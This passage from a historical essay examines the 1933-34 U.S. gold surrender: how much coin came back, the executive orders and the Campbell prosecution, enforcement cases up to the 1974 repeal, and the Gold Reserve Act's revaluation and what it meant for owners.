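- **Friedman and Schwartz's estimates.** About $93 million of coin had been lost or exported ($12.7 million plus $80 million), which leaves $532 million of coin on March 4. They put lost certificates at $24 million at most, which leaves $736 million of those. The base for both together is $1,268 million.
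- **The Federal Reserve's assumption, taken to its limit.** The only coin still in private hands was the $12 million that people later turned in. The base for coin is then $338 million plus $12 million, or $350 million. With $736 million of certificates, the base for both is $1,086 million.

The last row of the table uses the same assumptions but starts at the end of March. At that point $367 million of coin was still outstanding, and owners returned $80 million of it by the end of January. The base is $367 million if all of that coin existed, $274 million after Friedman and Schwartz's deductions, and $92 million under the Federal Reserve's assumption.

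| Gold returned by January 31, 1934 | Everything existed | Friedman and Schwartz | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, from March 4 | 338 ÷ 625 = 54% | 338 ÷ 532 = 64% | 338 ÷ 350 = 97% |
| Certificates, from March 4 | 582 ÷ 760 = 77% | 582 ÷ 736 = 79% | 582 ÷ 736 = 79% |
| Coin and certificates, from March 4 | 920 ÷ 1,385 = 66% | 920 ÷ 1,268 = 73% | 920 ÷ 1,086 = 85% |
| Coin, from the end of March | 80 ÷ 367 = 22% | 80 ÷ 274 = 29% | 80 ÷ 92 = 87% |

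The rate for certificates barely changes, because most of the missing ones eventually turned up. Of the $178 million still outstanding in January 1934, only $30 million remained on the books at the end of 1960. Certificates were worth only their face value after 1934, so their holders gained nothing by hiding them.

The estimated share of gold coin returned depends almost entirely on the dispute over the $287 million. Friedman and Schwartz's estimates, the best available, put the share returned from March 4 at a little under two thirds. The rate from the end of March is closer to a test of the April order, and it is much lower. On their figures, less than 30% of the coin, by value, still in private hands when the order came out had reached the authorities ten months later.

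That low rate does not prove widespread lawbreaking in 1933, because the April order let each person keep $100. By Friedman and Schwartz's estimates, people still held $194 million of coin in January 1934 ($287 million minus $93 million). About 1.9 million people keeping $100 each, in a country of about 125 million, could have held all of it without breaking that order. Nobody knows how the coin was divided among owners. The allowance does not excuse coin kept after the December order took effect, the date Friedman and Schwartz used for their claim of illegality.

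The official figures behind all of these rates have other gaps. They leave out gold bars, and there is no estimate of how much bullion Americans held or delivered. They also leave out gold that Americans held abroad, except for coin that left the country without record and was mistakenly still counted as domestic. The totals measure dollars, not how many people complied, so one owner with $700,000 counted for as much as 7,000 families with $100 each.

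### Claims about the rate

A comment below Henderson's post shows how a false figure can start. Henderson had explained the footnote by supposing that the government expected an amount *x* of gold and found only 0.8*x*. A reader took this to mean that 20 percent of owners had defied the order. Henderson replied that the number was hypothetical and that he had not done the calculation. On the figures above, the share of coin and certificates that had not come back was 34 percent if all of it still existed, 27 percent on Friedman and Schwartz's estimates and 15 percent on the Federal Reserve's assumption. Twenty percent falls inside this range by chance, and it would be a share of the dollar value rather than of owners.

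The Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market think tank, refers to "compliance, however minimal" (FEE 2023). That is wrong for the period from March as a whole, during which at least half the coin and three quarters of the certificates came back, and is defensible only for coin after the end of March. *Why The U.S. Government Will Never Confiscate Gold Again*, an article by the commodities consultancy CPM Group, describes the surrender as "entirely 'voluntary'". It correctly adds that most of the gold came back in the month before the order, but "voluntary" is hard to reconcile with a threat to publish names, a Treasury that made banks surrender their gold before it would help them, and the prison terms that backed the April order.

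## Prosecutions and seizures, 1933 to 1974

The April order relied on owners to bring in their gold. Over the next nine months the government added sworn reports, licences and a second kind of penalty. The resulting ban on private gold lasted until the end of 1974.

### The August orders

On August 28, 1933, Roosevelt replaced the April order with Executive Order 6260, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York sent to the banks in its district three days later. Everyone who owned gold, or held it for someone else, had fifteen days to send the Treasury a sworn return. The return had to state the kind, amount and location of the gold, and explain why ordinary currency would not serve the owner's purpose. A bank storing a customer's gold bars therefore had to report them even if the customer did not.

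A return also counted as an application for a licence. After thirty days nobody could possess gold, or keep any legal interest in it, without a licence. Treasury regulations of September 12 extended the deadline for returns to September 18 and required owners to file three copies with the local tax collector. The collector sent one copy to Washington and another to the reserve bank, which recommended whether to grant the licence.

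The Treasury could license gold for industrial use, for re-export, for foreign central banks that had owned it since before April 20, and for transactions that required gold. A person who wanted to keep gold as savings had no grounds for a licence. By filing a return, he told the Treasury where his gold was and started a process that would end with him surrendering it.

The August order exempted rare coins and holdings of up to $100 from returns and licences. Unlike the April allowance, this $100 could include bullion. Buying gold also required a licence, although people who used it in their trade could top up their stocks to $100 without one.

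On August 29, *Executive Order 6261* (Roosevelt, 1933) authorised the Treasury to accept newly mined gold and sell it on the owner's behalf. The order concerned mines, which could expect a better price abroad than $20.67 an ounce.

Roosevelt signed the August orders before Frederick Barber Campbell had asked his bank for his gold, so they cannot have been a response to his prosecution, as popular accounts sometimes claim when they say his case exposed a flaw in the April order. Campbell was indicted a month after the signing, and the ruling came in November. The government also charged him with breaking the August order, not the April one. Woolsey, the judge in his case, thought the returns were obviously meant to tell the Secretary of the Treasury where to send his demands if he decided to requisition gold.

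### Campbell's suit and indictment

Campbell was an elderly Manhattan lawyer who had bought his gold before the banking crisis. According to Time's *Gold Indictment No. 1*, he walked into the Chase National Bank on October 11, 1932, with an armed guard and 13 gold bars, which the Federal Reserve Bank had just given him in exchange for gold certificates. He deposited 14 more on January 25, 1933. Time valued the 27 bars at $135,000 at the old price, or about 6,500 ounces. Chase agreed in writing to keep them for a fee and return them on demand, so they remained Campbell's property, unlike money in a bank account.

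The April order had required Campbell to deliver the bars by May 1, and he had not done so. On September 13 Chase sent him a blank return and told him that the bank would have to file its own. It warned him again that it would have to surrender any unlicensed gold when the thirty days ran out. Campbell demanded his bars on September 16. Two days later Chase refused, citing the executive orders, and reported the bars to the tax collector. Campbell filed no return.

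He sued Chase in federal court on September 26, asking the judge to make the bank honour its contract. A grand jury indicted him the next day for failing to file the return. United Press Association's *Charge of Hoarding* called this the country's first indictment for gold hoarding and reported that Campbell said he did not care if he went to jail in defence of his constitutional rights.

Woolsey dated the indictment to September 28, but the newspapers are better evidence. The press cable is datelined September 27. Another copy, in the Evening Post's *Gold Hoarding* (1933), shows that the cable reached New Zealand at 2 p.m. on September 28, when it was still the evening of September 27 in New York. The court may have formally recorded the indictment on September 28.

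The cable valued the bars at $209,000, or about $32 an ounce, because gold had become more expensive abroad as the dollar fell. Campbell would have lost about $74,000 by delivering them at the official rate. The maximum fine for disobeying was $10,000, so prison was the only serious deterrent for an owner with this much gold.

On October 5 the grand jury issued a new indictment that repeated the charge that Campbell had failed to file a return and added a charge that he had continued to own at least $200,000 of bullion without a licence. Campbell, who acted as his own lawyer, then sued the United States attorney, George Medalie, to stop the prosecution.

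### Woolsey's ruling

Woolsey decided all the cases on November 16, and he dismissed both of Campbell's suits without ruling on the constitutional question. The dispute with Chase concerned an ordinary contract between two New York parties, so it belonged in a state court. Campbell did not need a separate suit against Medalie because he could make the same arguments in his criminal case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit affirmed the ruling against him in *Campbell v. Chase Nat. Bank*, and in October 1934 the Supreme Court declined to review either suit.

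In the criminal case, Campbell argued that the charges were invalid even if the facts were true, because Congress had power over money but gold bars were a commodity that only the states could regulate. Woolsey answered that the question was how bullion affected money, since the government could coin it or issue certificates against it. He relied partly on a 1910 decision in which the Supreme Court had upheld a ban on exporting silver coin from the Philippines. He acknowledged that regulating bars went further than regulating coin, but thought the difference was small. He also held that Congress could authorise the Secretary of the Treasury to requisition gold, provided that owners received the just compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires when the government takes private property for public use.

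Woolsey then found that Roosevelt had exceeded his powers under the President's part of the statute, which dealt with hoarding. Under the August order, nobody without a licence could keep any interest in gold, so an unlicensed owner could comply only by giving up his title. Woolsey called this "neither a regulation nor a prohibition, but a requisition". Only the Secretary could order a requisition, so Woolsey dismissed the charge of holding gold without a licence.

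Which official ordered the surrender affected the owner's right to payment. Courts treat the government as having promised compensation only if Congress gave the official who took the property the power to do so. Woolsey cited the case of General Randall, who in 1900 seized land in Alaska for an army post, including a company's mining claim. The Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing for the seizure until the Secretary of War, who had the power to take land, approved it. By the same logic, an owner who surrendered gold on the President's order, under threat of prison, might have no legal claim to payment.

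Woolsey called the August order "in effect, confiscatory" because, unlike the April order, it did not promise payment. An owner who delivered gold under it depended on the government's goodwill to be paid. The risk of not being paid was partly theoretical, since banks had been paying for gold all year.

He added that Roosevelt had also lacked the power to issue the April order, which required people to deliver their gold. The government had not charged Campbell under that order, so the remark did not settle whether it was valid. The judge's conclusion would have been of little use to anyone who wanted his gold back, because the Secretary could have demanded it again.

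The charge of failing to file a return survived because Congress had expressly allowed the President to demand sworn information. Campbell objected that "hoarding" was too vague a word for a criminal law. Woolsey pointed out that the charge was about a missing return, and quoted dictionary examples of "hoarding" going back to Shakespeare. He also thought Campbell had implicitly classed himself as a hoarder by suing to escape the rules.

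Campbell's better argument was that filing a return would have forced him to admit that he had disobeyed the April order. Woolsey followed a 1927 Supreme Court decision about tax returns, which held that a person must file the return and can then object to particular questions on it. He ruled that Campbell had to stand trial for failing to file, but suspended his own order for twenty days so that either side could appeal.

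Summaries that say the prosecution failed leave out this charge, although it is unclear whether Campbell was ever tried on it. They also say the government eventually took his gold. The government could lawfully demand the bars starting December 28, when the Secretary of the Treasury issued his own order.

### The December order and the $100 exemption

Henry Morgenthau, then acting Secretary of the Treasury, ordered everyone under United States jurisdiction to deliver their gold "forthwith". He cited the power Congress had given his office, which corrected the defect Woolsey had found, and Roosevelt approved the order.

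The ruling was probably not the only reason the administration acted against private owners. In a statement published by the Federal Reserve Board, its governor, Eugene Black, reported that on December 14 that year officials had considered using the same power to take the reserve banks' own gold. Black objected, and the administration withdrew the plan on December 29. The administration was preparing to raise the gold price, so it would have had a reason to act against private owners even if Campbell had never sued.

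The exemption for small holdings no longer helped ordinary owners. The order kept the $100 limit but applied it to unmelted scrap gold and sweepings, such as the filings on a jeweller's bench. The United Press Association's cable *Sweeping Order* wrongly reported that individuals could keep gold worth up to $100. Anyone who relied on that report and kept five double eagles, with a face value of $100, would have broken the law.

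A married couple who had split their coins and kept $200 under the April order now had to deliver all of it. If they did not, the government could sue them for a penalty of $400, twice the value of the gold.

Morgenthau also removed the $2.50 gold piece, the quarter eagle, from the exemption for rare coins. Two weeks later he let collectors keep up to four of each date, design and mint as part of a collection. Roosevelt then amended the August order so that collectors could buy rare coins from one another without a licence.

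Banks were more active in this collection than in April's. The Treasury asked them, through the reserve banks, to telephone or telegraph every customer they had reason to believe held gold. When an owner delivered the gold, he and the bank signed a confirmation and mailed it to the Treasurer the same day.

| | April 5, 1933 | August 28, 1933 | December 28, 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by | The President | The President | The acting Secretary of the Treasury, with the President's approval |
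| Main duty | Deliver gold by May 1 | Report gold under oath by September 18 and hold none without a licence after September 27 | Deliver all gold at once, with a final date later set at January 17, 1934 |
| Small holdings exempted | $100 in coin and certificates | $100 in coin, bullion and certificates | $100 in unmelted scrap and sweepings |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 fine and ten years in prison | $10,000 fine and ten years in prison | Twice the value of the gold withheld |

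### What happened to late deliverers

The December order set no final date. In an order of January 15, 1934, the U.S. Treasury declared that owners had had reasonable time to comply and gave them until midnight on January 17. After that, it could pay anyone who delivered gold late part of the usual amount or nothing. It would count whatever it withheld towards the penalty and kept the right to sue for the rest.

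On February 1, the day after the official gold price rose, the Treasury told the reserve banks that the increase did not change what people who delivered gold late would be paid. The Treasury also wanted those people's names. On February 3, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's circular *Information from the Secretary of the Treasury Relative to Names and Addresses* (1934) told banks in its district to record the name and address of everyone who delivered gold, along with the amount. Banks also had to obtain a signed statement explaining why the person had not delivered the gold earlier. They had to send any gold they already held to the reserve bank immediately, with a note explaining why no statements came with it.

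These rules gave people little reason to come forward. Suppose someone found fifteen double eagles in a dead relative's desk in February 1934. At the new price, the gold in them was worth about $508. If he took them to a bank, he would get $300 at most, have to sign an explanation that the Treasury could use against him, and still risk a $600 penalty. If he kept them, he would probably face no consequences.

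The Treasury had a reason to be strict, since paying late deliverers $35 an ounce would have left them much better off than people who had obeyed on time. But it could have dropped the signed statement and the threat of a penalty, and paid $20.67 an ounce to anyone who came forward. That would have treated late and prompt deliverers alike and might have brought in more gold.

### Two kinds of penalty

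After the Gold Reserve Act passed on January 30, 1934, the government could act against illegal gold under two statutes. The amended Trading with the Enemy Act, the basis for the August order, carried fines and imprisonment. The Gold Reserve Act made illegally held gold forfeit to the government and added a civil penalty of twice its value. Defendants argued that the newer law had replaced the older one, which would have ruled out prison for gold offenses.

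Writing for the federal appeals court in San Francisco in *Farber v. United States*, Stephens (1940) rejected this argument. He explained that the older law punished people who broke the rules wilfully, while the Gold Reserve Act was meant to get the metal into the government's possession. The Act therefore applied even to someone who had broken the rules through carelessness, who could lose the gold and owe twice its value without having committed a crime.

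Two months later, in *Ruffino v. United States* (Healy, 1940), the same court held that Congress, in the Gold Reserve Act, had ratified all of the President's gold orders, including the August one. Prosecutors could therefore rely on the August order even though Woolsey had struck down part of it in 1933.

### Cases against buyers, refiners and dealers

Gus Farber was a diamond and jewellery merchant in San Francisco. In the autumn of 1938 a man named Posner, working for a buyer called Anolik, approached him about buying gold coins. The Secret Service, a Treasury agency, learned of the talks and told Posner that it knew. Posner continued to negotiate and kept the agents informed. On about February 21, 1939, Farber acquired and sold thirteen $20 gold pieces, containing about $440 worth of gold at the official price.

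The Secret Service arrested more than a dozen people in New York, San Francisco, San Jose and Oakland in the same operation and seized about $24,000 in gold. A jury convicted Farber of acquiring gold coin without a licence. On appeal he argued that the agents had entrapped him, but the court rejected the defence because it applies only when officers instigate a crime, and the deal was already under discussion when the agents found out about it. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in November 1940.

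Farber also relied on the exemption for rare coins. The trial judge had told the jury to acquit if Farber bought the coins for their special value to collectors, and not just for their gold. The rules still had no list of rare coins, so a jury had to decide why a defendant had bought them. This gave dealers a plausible excuse and made every case against them depend on evidence of intent, which may be why the Secret Service wanted to watch a sale from the inside.

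In July 1939 Louis Ruffino of Sutter Creek, a town in California's gold-mining country, acquired about 78.5 ounces of bullion that was 84 percent pure. It contained about 66 ounces of pure gold, worth some $2,300. American gold coins were 90 percent pure, so the bullion was probably local mine gold, not melted coin. Ruffino pleaded guilty to one charge, the government dropped two others, and the judge sentenced him to six months in jail and a $500 fine. He appealed, arguing that acquiring bullion was not a crime under either statute, and lost. His offence was buying gold, although some accounts describe it as possession.

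The licensing system was also open to fraud. David Baraban and his son Jacob ran a refining company that lost its licence to deal in scrap gold. They kept operating under a licence issued to Minnie Sarch, who they later admitted had nothing to do with the business. When government agents raided the premises, they found a cigar box of gold-filled scrap in a showcase and a hidden box of American and foreign gold coins. The government seized the coins and charged Baraban with conspiracy to defraud the United States.

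Other people lied about where gold came from. In *Fuller v. United States*, the court upheld the convictions of two people who had sworn that gold came from a particular mine. The jury could infer that it came from somewhere else and that the defendants had not mined it themselves. The mints would buy gold only if they were satisfied that nobody had held it illegally, so someone with a convincing affidavit could pass off old or stolen gold as a miner's output.

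Licensing was therefore harder to enforce than a simple ban would have been, because the lawful business of dentists, jewellers, refiners and mines gave cover to people moving gold illegally. Officials had to check who held each licence, who actually ran the business and where the metal came from.

Apart from Campbell, the defendants in these cases were charged over buying gold, refining it or lying about it. None of the defendants had simply kept coins at home since 1933. The government could detect a sale when one party talked, and it could raid a refinery, but it had no lead on a hidden coin until the owner tried to sell it. Even Campbell came to its attention through a bank that was required to report him.

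Court opinions are a poor guide to how much enforcement there was, because cases that ended in a guilty plea without an appeal usually produced no opinion. None of the opinions described here includes an official count of prosecutions or of the gold the government recovered, so the cases alone do not show whether enforcement was rare or mostly unreported.

### Enforcement after the Depression

The ban lasted decades longer than the emergency. In 1954, Judge Harlan of the federal appeals court in New York heard the appeal of a man named Wiesner, whom a jury had convicted of conspiring to violate the Gold Reserve Act. The U.S. Treasury Department reissued its gold regulations that year, amended them in 1961, and still had them in force in 1969.

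In August 1962 a New York grand jury indicted two men for acquiring about $7,500 of bullion without a licence. The case, *United States v. Lane* (Sugarman, 1963), rested on the executive order that Roosevelt issued almost 29 years earlier to deal with a banking emergency. At $35 an ounce, that was a little over 200 ounces of gold, about a thirtieth of what Campbell kept at Chase.

Gerritt Johannes Van Leeuwen was convicted of illegally importing gold coins. His appeal concerned whether the Post Office could hold two of his packages without a warrant, and it was still in the courts in June 1970 (Solomon 1970, *United States v. Gerritt Johannes Van Leeuwen*).

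Collectors also needed permission from the Treasury's Office of Gold and Silver Operations to import coins. Stack's Bowers' *Counterfeiting a Mid 20th Century Story, Part 2*, a coin dealer's recollection, describes how in the 1960s the office refused a client's application to import a collection. The firm obtained a hearing, and the examiner found the office's conduct arbitrary, but the office still denied the licence. In late 1967 the official responsible retired, and within a month the government rescinded the rulings. By then the client had sold the collection abroad. The firm had an interest in the dispute and tells only its own side, but the story shows how much an exemption could depend on the official who administered it.

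Congress restored the right to own gold in a provision attached to a 1974 bill funding the International Development Association, an arm of the World Bank that lends to poor countries. President Gerald Ford signed the bill, and the provision took effect on December 31, 1974, nearly 42 years after the April 1933 order. Americans could again buy coins and bars without a licence.

Some litigation continued after the repeal. The United States attorney for northern Ohio sued over violations of the Gold Reserve Act regulations, and Contie ruled on the case in 1981 in *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. The suit presumably concerned conduct before the repeal, since the same conduct would have been lawful afterwards.

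### The 1933 double eagles

The government pursued one group of coins for much longer. The Mint struck double eagles in 1933, but the restrictions on gold kept it from issuing them, and it later melted down all but about 20. The Secret Service treated those as stolen. One that had belonged to King Farouk of Egypt sold in 2002 for more than $7.5 million, after the government agreed to make it legal to own.

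Joan Langbord and her sons Roy and David had ten others. They gave the coins to the Mint to authenticate, and the government refused to return them. In July 2011 a jury found that the coins had left the Mint unlawfully and still belonged to the United States, and the trial judge upheld the verdict. The family's lawyer told CoinWeek that the appeal would concern the limits of the government's power to confiscate property. A federal appeals court ruled for the government in 2016.

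The 1974 repeal did not help the Langbords, because their case concerned theft from the Mint, not the ban on owning gold. The case is therefore weak evidence of how long a ban on private ownership needs policing. The four decades of licences and prosecutions are better evidence of that. The case is more useful as evidence about records. The Mint's books were so detailed that they recorded a transaction involving three pennies, and the government could show that no 1933 double eagle had lawfully left the building. It had no comparable record for the millions of older double eagles that had circulated before 1933, and a 1924 coin kept illegally looked the same as one bought abroad after the ban ended.

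## The Gold Reserve Act and the price owners were paid

Owners who delivered their gold in 1933 received $20.67 an ounce. On January 31, 1934, the government raised the price to $35 and kept the whole increase, which is the main reason people call the surrender a confiscation.

### The gold purchase programme

The market price of gold stayed close to its old level for more than a month after the bank holiday. Friedman and Schwartz suggest that people expected the suspension of gold payments to be temporary, and the country had enough gold to defend the old price. On April 19 and 20, Roosevelt made clear that he would let the dollar fall, and he revised the embargo on gold exports. Gold rose to about $30 an ounce over the next three months, then moved between about $27 and nearly $35 until the end of January.

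From September 8 the Treasury bought gold from American miners at the estimated world price, less shipping and insurance. In October the government began to push the price up. On October 25 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal lending agency, started buying newly mined American gold, and a few days later it began buying gold abroad through the reserve banks. It raised its price almost daily. For a few weeks it bought enough gold abroad to make its announced price the market price, but from the end of November its price was above the market price abroad.

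The purchases were meant to raise farm prices by lowering the dollar's value. To buy gold in Paris or London, the RFC had to exchange dollars for francs or pounds, which made dollars cheaper. World markets set the price of cotton and wheat, so when the dollar bought fewer francs, a bale of cotton sold for more dollars. Friedman and Schwartz point out that buying wheat, perfume or foreign paintings would have affected these prices in much the same way. Buying gold put extra pressure on countries still on the gold standard, because they had promised to sell it at a fixed price and lost reserves as the Americans bought.

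Some of the people who had to carry out the policy disliked it. According to Lofthus in *The End of National Bank Notes*, Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the Treasury, resigned after clashing with Roosevelt over gold. The New York reserve bank acted as the agent for the purchases. Richardson and colleagues cite an account of its officers and directors debating whether they could ethically carry out a policy they considered unsound. They agreed to do so on the understanding that the Treasury took full responsibility.

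In the autumn of 1933 the government paid two prices for the same metal. A mine that sold an ounce of new gold received roughly the world price or more, while a household that delivered an ounce in coin received $20.67. The Treasury had set the September price to match what miners could have earned abroad without the embargo. The embargo also kept households from selling abroad, but the government did not compensate them.

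### What the Act added to the executive orders

Roosevelt asked Congress for new gold legislation on January 15, 1934, and signed the Gold Reserve Act on January 30. The Federal Reserve Board printed his message and the Act in its February Bulletin. The government had already ordered private owners to deliver their gold, but the twelve reserve banks still owned theirs. Roosevelt told Congress that he could have taken the banks' gold by executive action but preferred a specific law for so important a step.

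Section 2 of the Act transferred all the reserve banks' gold to the United States. In return the Treasury credited them with the same number of dollars, payable in a new kind of gold certificate that private people could not hold. On February 10 Roosevelt assured Black, the Board's governor, that the banks had "simply exchanged their gold for gold certificates".

The reserve banks gave up their gold on January 30, and Roosevelt signed the proclamation raising the price at 3:10 the next afternoon. A reserve bank that gave up a million ounces received certificates for $20.67 million, which a day later represented only about 590,600 ounces. If the price had risen first, the gain would have appeared on the reserve banks' books. Congress thus gave the reserve banks, whose shares belong to their member banks, the same terms that households had received.

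Section 13 declared that everything the President or the Secretary of the Treasury had done under the Emergency Banking Act, or under the monetary provisions of the law of May 12, 1933, was "approved, ratified, and confirmed". This met Woolsey's objection that Roosevelt had used a power Congress had given to the Secretary.

Section 3 made licensing permanent. People could acquire, hold, move, melt, import or export gold "in any form" only as Treasury regulations allowed. The regulations could permit industrial, professional and artistic use, the settlement of international balances by the reserve banks, and other purposes consistent with the Act. Roosevelt's 1933 orders had relied on a declared emergency and, at least nominally, on a ban on hoarding. Neither appeared in Section 3, which had no expiry date. The new regulations also made one of the April order's vague limits specific by barring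 the mints from selling a licensed manufacturer more than three months' supply.

The Act ended gold coinage and required the Treasury to melt its gold coin into bars. It also created a stabilization fund, now called the Exchange Stabilization Fund, with $2 billion for the Secretary to use to steady the dollar's exchange rate. He could buy and sell gold, foreign exchange and securities with the President's approval, and no other officer could review his decisions. The President received an audit of the fund each year. Unlike the licensing rules, these powers were to lapse after two years, or three if the President extended them.

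### The arithmetic of the revaluation

Roosevelt raised the price of gold by reducing the weight of the gold dollar. He cut its pure gold from 23.22 grains to 13.714, or 59.06 percent of the former weight. An ounce is 480 grains, so its price rose to $35, an increase of 69 percent.

An owner who delivered 100 ounces of pure gold by the deadline of May 1, 1933 received $2,067. Nine months later the same gold was priced at $3,500, a difference of $1,433.

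The Treasury gained the same $14.33 an ounce on a much larger amount. Friedman and Schwartz put its gold stock in early 1934 at 200 million ounces, which implies a gain of about $2.87 billion. The uses they list for the money add up to slightly less, probably because the 200 million is rounded.

| Use of the gain | Amount |
|---|---|
| Exchange Stabilization Fund | $2,000 million |
| Redeeming national bank notes | $645 million |
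| Transfers to the reserve banks for loans to industry | $27 million |
| Losses in melting gold coin | $2 million |
| Remaining in the Treasury's general fund | $141 million |
| Total | $2,815 million |

The second item began on Christmas Eve 1934, when Thomas Jefferson Coolidge III, who had taken Acheson's old post, proposed retiring the notes that national banks issued against government bonds. Lofthus quotes his memorandum, in which Coolidge acknowledged that the gain from devaluation "should only be used for a very special purpose". Coolidge wanted to borrow the money from the stabilization fund, but it came from the rest of the gain.

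The gain was a bookkeeping entry until the Treasury spent it. The law now required the Treasury to hold less gold for each dollar of gold certificates, so it could issue nearly $3 billion more certificates without acquiring any gold. It could exchange the certificates for a deposit at the reserve banks and write cheques on that deposit. Friedman and Schwartz observe that Congress could have achieved the same effect by letting the Treasury print nearly $3 billion of paper money.

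Most of the gain came from gold that the reserve banks and the Treasury already held. Owners, including commercial banks, returned about $920 million of coin and certificates between March 4, 1933 and the end of January 1934. A 69 percent increase on that is about $638 million, or 23 percent of the total gain. Only about $220 million came in between April 5 and the end of 1933, and the gain on it was about $152 million, or 5 percent of the total. These figures leave out privately held bars, for which no estimate exists.

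### Whether owners lost

Critics say the government forced people to sell and then took the profit. Defenders reply that owners received the full legal value of their gold in money that could still buy the same goods.

Price data largely support the defenders' view of what the money would buy. The Federal Reserve Board reported that by the end of January 1934 wholesale prices were about 21 percent above their low of the previous spring. An owner who had received $2,067 would have needed about $2,500 to buy the same goods at wholesale. But the prices households paid rose much more slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index rose by about 5 percent between April 1933 and January 1934, and by a little over 6 percent by the end of 1934. For ordinary purchases, the owner was short by about $100 in January 1934 and $130 in December.

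Many owners fared better over the longer term. In Richardson and colleagues' chart, the price level is lowest in March 1933 and does not return to its 1926 level until 1944. Someone who put away gold coins in 1926 and surrendered them in 1933 received money that bought more in 1934 than it had when they saved it. An owner who bought in February 1933 had no such gain to offset the rise in prices after March.

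Owners still lost by surrendering their gold, because its price rose 69 percent, far more than other prices did. An owner free to keep 100 ounces and sell them at $35 could have bought 69 percent more than one who surrendered the same amount and kept the cash. Even after adjusting for inflation since the spring of 1933, the 100 ounces would have bought about 61 percent more than they did then at consumer prices, and 40 percent more at wholesale prices. Most of the $1,433 was therefore a real gain that the surrendering owner gave up.

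It is harder to settle whether that gain should have been his. Gold rose because the government decided to lower the dollar, and it might not have done so if Americans could still have demanded gold from the banks. On this view, the surrender deprived owners only of a windfall that depended on the surrender itself. Owners also received their money at once and could put it into something else. Friedman and Schwartz found that the dollar prices of cotton, wheat, tobacco and petroleum products rose roughly in proportion to the fall of the dollar, so someone who exchanged double eagles for wheat in April 1933 could have kept much of the gain. But the same policy enriched cotton farmers by raising the value of their cotton, and the government did not take that increase. Many people had also bought gold to protect themselves against a fall in the dollar, and the government removed that protection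 just before they needed it.

The date of delivery matters too, because compensation for property the government takes is usually its fair market value at the time. Gold sold for about $20.67 an ounce until April 19, so owners who had returned it by then received the market price. They accounted for at least three quarters of the gold returned in 1933. Only $60 million, or 7 percent, came back in the second half of the year, when the market price was well above $20.67.

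By the final deadline of January 17, 1934, the market price was about $33 an ounce. An owner who delivered 100 ounces that day received $2,067, or 63 percent of the gold's market value of about $3,300. He could also expect the official price to rise, because on January 15, the day the Treasury set the deadline, Roosevelt asked Congress to cap the gold dollar at 60 percent of its old weight, which meant a price of at least $34.45. The charge of confiscation is much stronger against the December order than against the April order.

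In the same message, Roosevelt argued that the government should own any increase in the value of the gold stock because "with equal justice" it would bear the loss if the public interest later required a heavier gold dollar. Section 7 of the Act did assign that loss to the Treasury. But Congress also adopted the 60 percent cap, which prevented the President from lowering the price below $34.45 an ounce. Unless Congress changed the law, the government was risking a loss of 55 cents an ounce in return for a gain of $14.33.

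The law offered owners little help because it valued gold at a price the government set. A note on Woolsey's ruling, signed C. B. P. in the St. Louis Law Review's *Comment on Recent Decisions*, explained that an owner is entitled to a full equivalent of what he loses, but if gold is worth only what the government declares, the government decides how much it owes. The note concluded that compensation was "largely shorn of its essential effect", and that it might be more logical to treat the requisition as an exercise of the police power, the general power to regulate, under which the government often owes nothing.

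### The Swiss company's double eagles

On February 27, 1933, during the run on New York's gold, Uebersee Finanz-Korporation, a Swiss company with no place of business in the United States, bought 62,500 American double eagles. The coins had a face value of $1,250,000 and contained about 60,500 ounces of gold. Three days later the company stored them with Ladenburg, Thalmann & Co., a New York banking firm that agreed to return them on demand.

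In May the company asked for a licence to export the coins, which it proposed to credit to the Swiss central bank. The Treasury refused in July. The Attorney General had advised that the April 5 order did not apply to foreign owners outside American jurisdiction, even though it defined a "person" regardless of citizenship. The company therefore did not have to deliver its gold, but the April 20 order still stopped it from exporting it.

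After the Gold Reserve Act, the company asked to move the coins to the New York reserve bank, to be held for the Swiss central bank. In May 1935 Coolidge, then acting Secretary, turned down the request and ordered delivery in return for payment. The Treasury held off until mid-June while the company's lawyers negotiated. On June 14 the lawyers demanded the coins from Ladenburg, which refused and began loading them onto a truck bound for the reserve bank. The company sued, and a restraining order stopped the delivery.

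Uebersee Finanz-Korporation lost in the trial court and again on appeal. Hand (1936), in *Uebersee Finanz-Korporation Aktien Gesellschaft v. Rosen*, wrote that it was doubtful whether the 1933 law covered a foreign owner's gold, but that the 1934 Act plainly did. Roosevelt had asked Congress for title to "American-owned monetary gold", but the Act's licensing section applied to "gold" without that limit and covered gold in custody for foreign account. Hand saw no reason to treat foreign citizens better than Americans. He also rejected the argument that the Act punished past conduct, because its penalties applied to people who kept holding gold after it passed.

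The Treasury's instructions of January 17, 1934 set the price of coin at its face amount, and Hand noted that section 13 had ratified them. He added that the coins had no special value to protect, because the company could neither sell them in the United States nor export them to a country where they would fetch more. The law review note had described this circular valuation. The government had closed the market, and the court treated the lack of a market as proof that the face amount was enough. Hand relied on the Supreme Court's decision a year earlier against Nortz, an American holder of gold certificates who had claimed the price difference.

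The ruling left the company entitled to $1.25 million in other money for gold that it could have turned into more than $2.1 million in Switzerland. The shortfall of about $866,000 was enough to make a foreign company reconsider storing gold in New York. The $2.1 million figure matches the $35 price, so the loss was smaller when the company first applied in May 1933.

British-American Tobacco, a British company, also lost. It had demanded bullion from the New York reserve bank in late 1933, between Woolsey's ruling and the December order, when it was unclear whether private owners were under a valid order to deliver gold. In *British-American Tobacco Co. v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York* (1939), the Second Circuit found that the bank had not wrongfully withheld the bullion, because the company would have had to hand it straight back.

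Foreign governments and central banks did not have to deliver their gold, and the Treasury could license its export if they had held it since before April 20, 1933. The Swiss company's coins were private property on that date, so offering them to the Swiss central bank in May came too late.

The gap between official and private owners widened after the revaluation. On January 31, 1934 the Treasury announced that it would sell gold to foreign central banks at $35 an ounce plus a quarter of one percent whenever exchange rates made exporting gold worthwhile. The Swiss company could not buy any, but a central bank could buy about 35,600 ounces at that price for $1.25 million, or 59 percent of what the company had to give up for the same sum.

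## The Gold Clause Cases

Hand's ruling against the Swiss company relied on a Supreme Court decision of February 18, 1935. The Court ruled on four disputes that day, known together as the Gold Clause Cases. In each, the holder of a promise of gold wanted extra paper dollars because gold had become more expensive, and the government's position won five to four. The Justices decided something narrower than the validity of the gold surrender, although people often cite the cases as approving it.

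### The Joint Resolution of June 5, 1933

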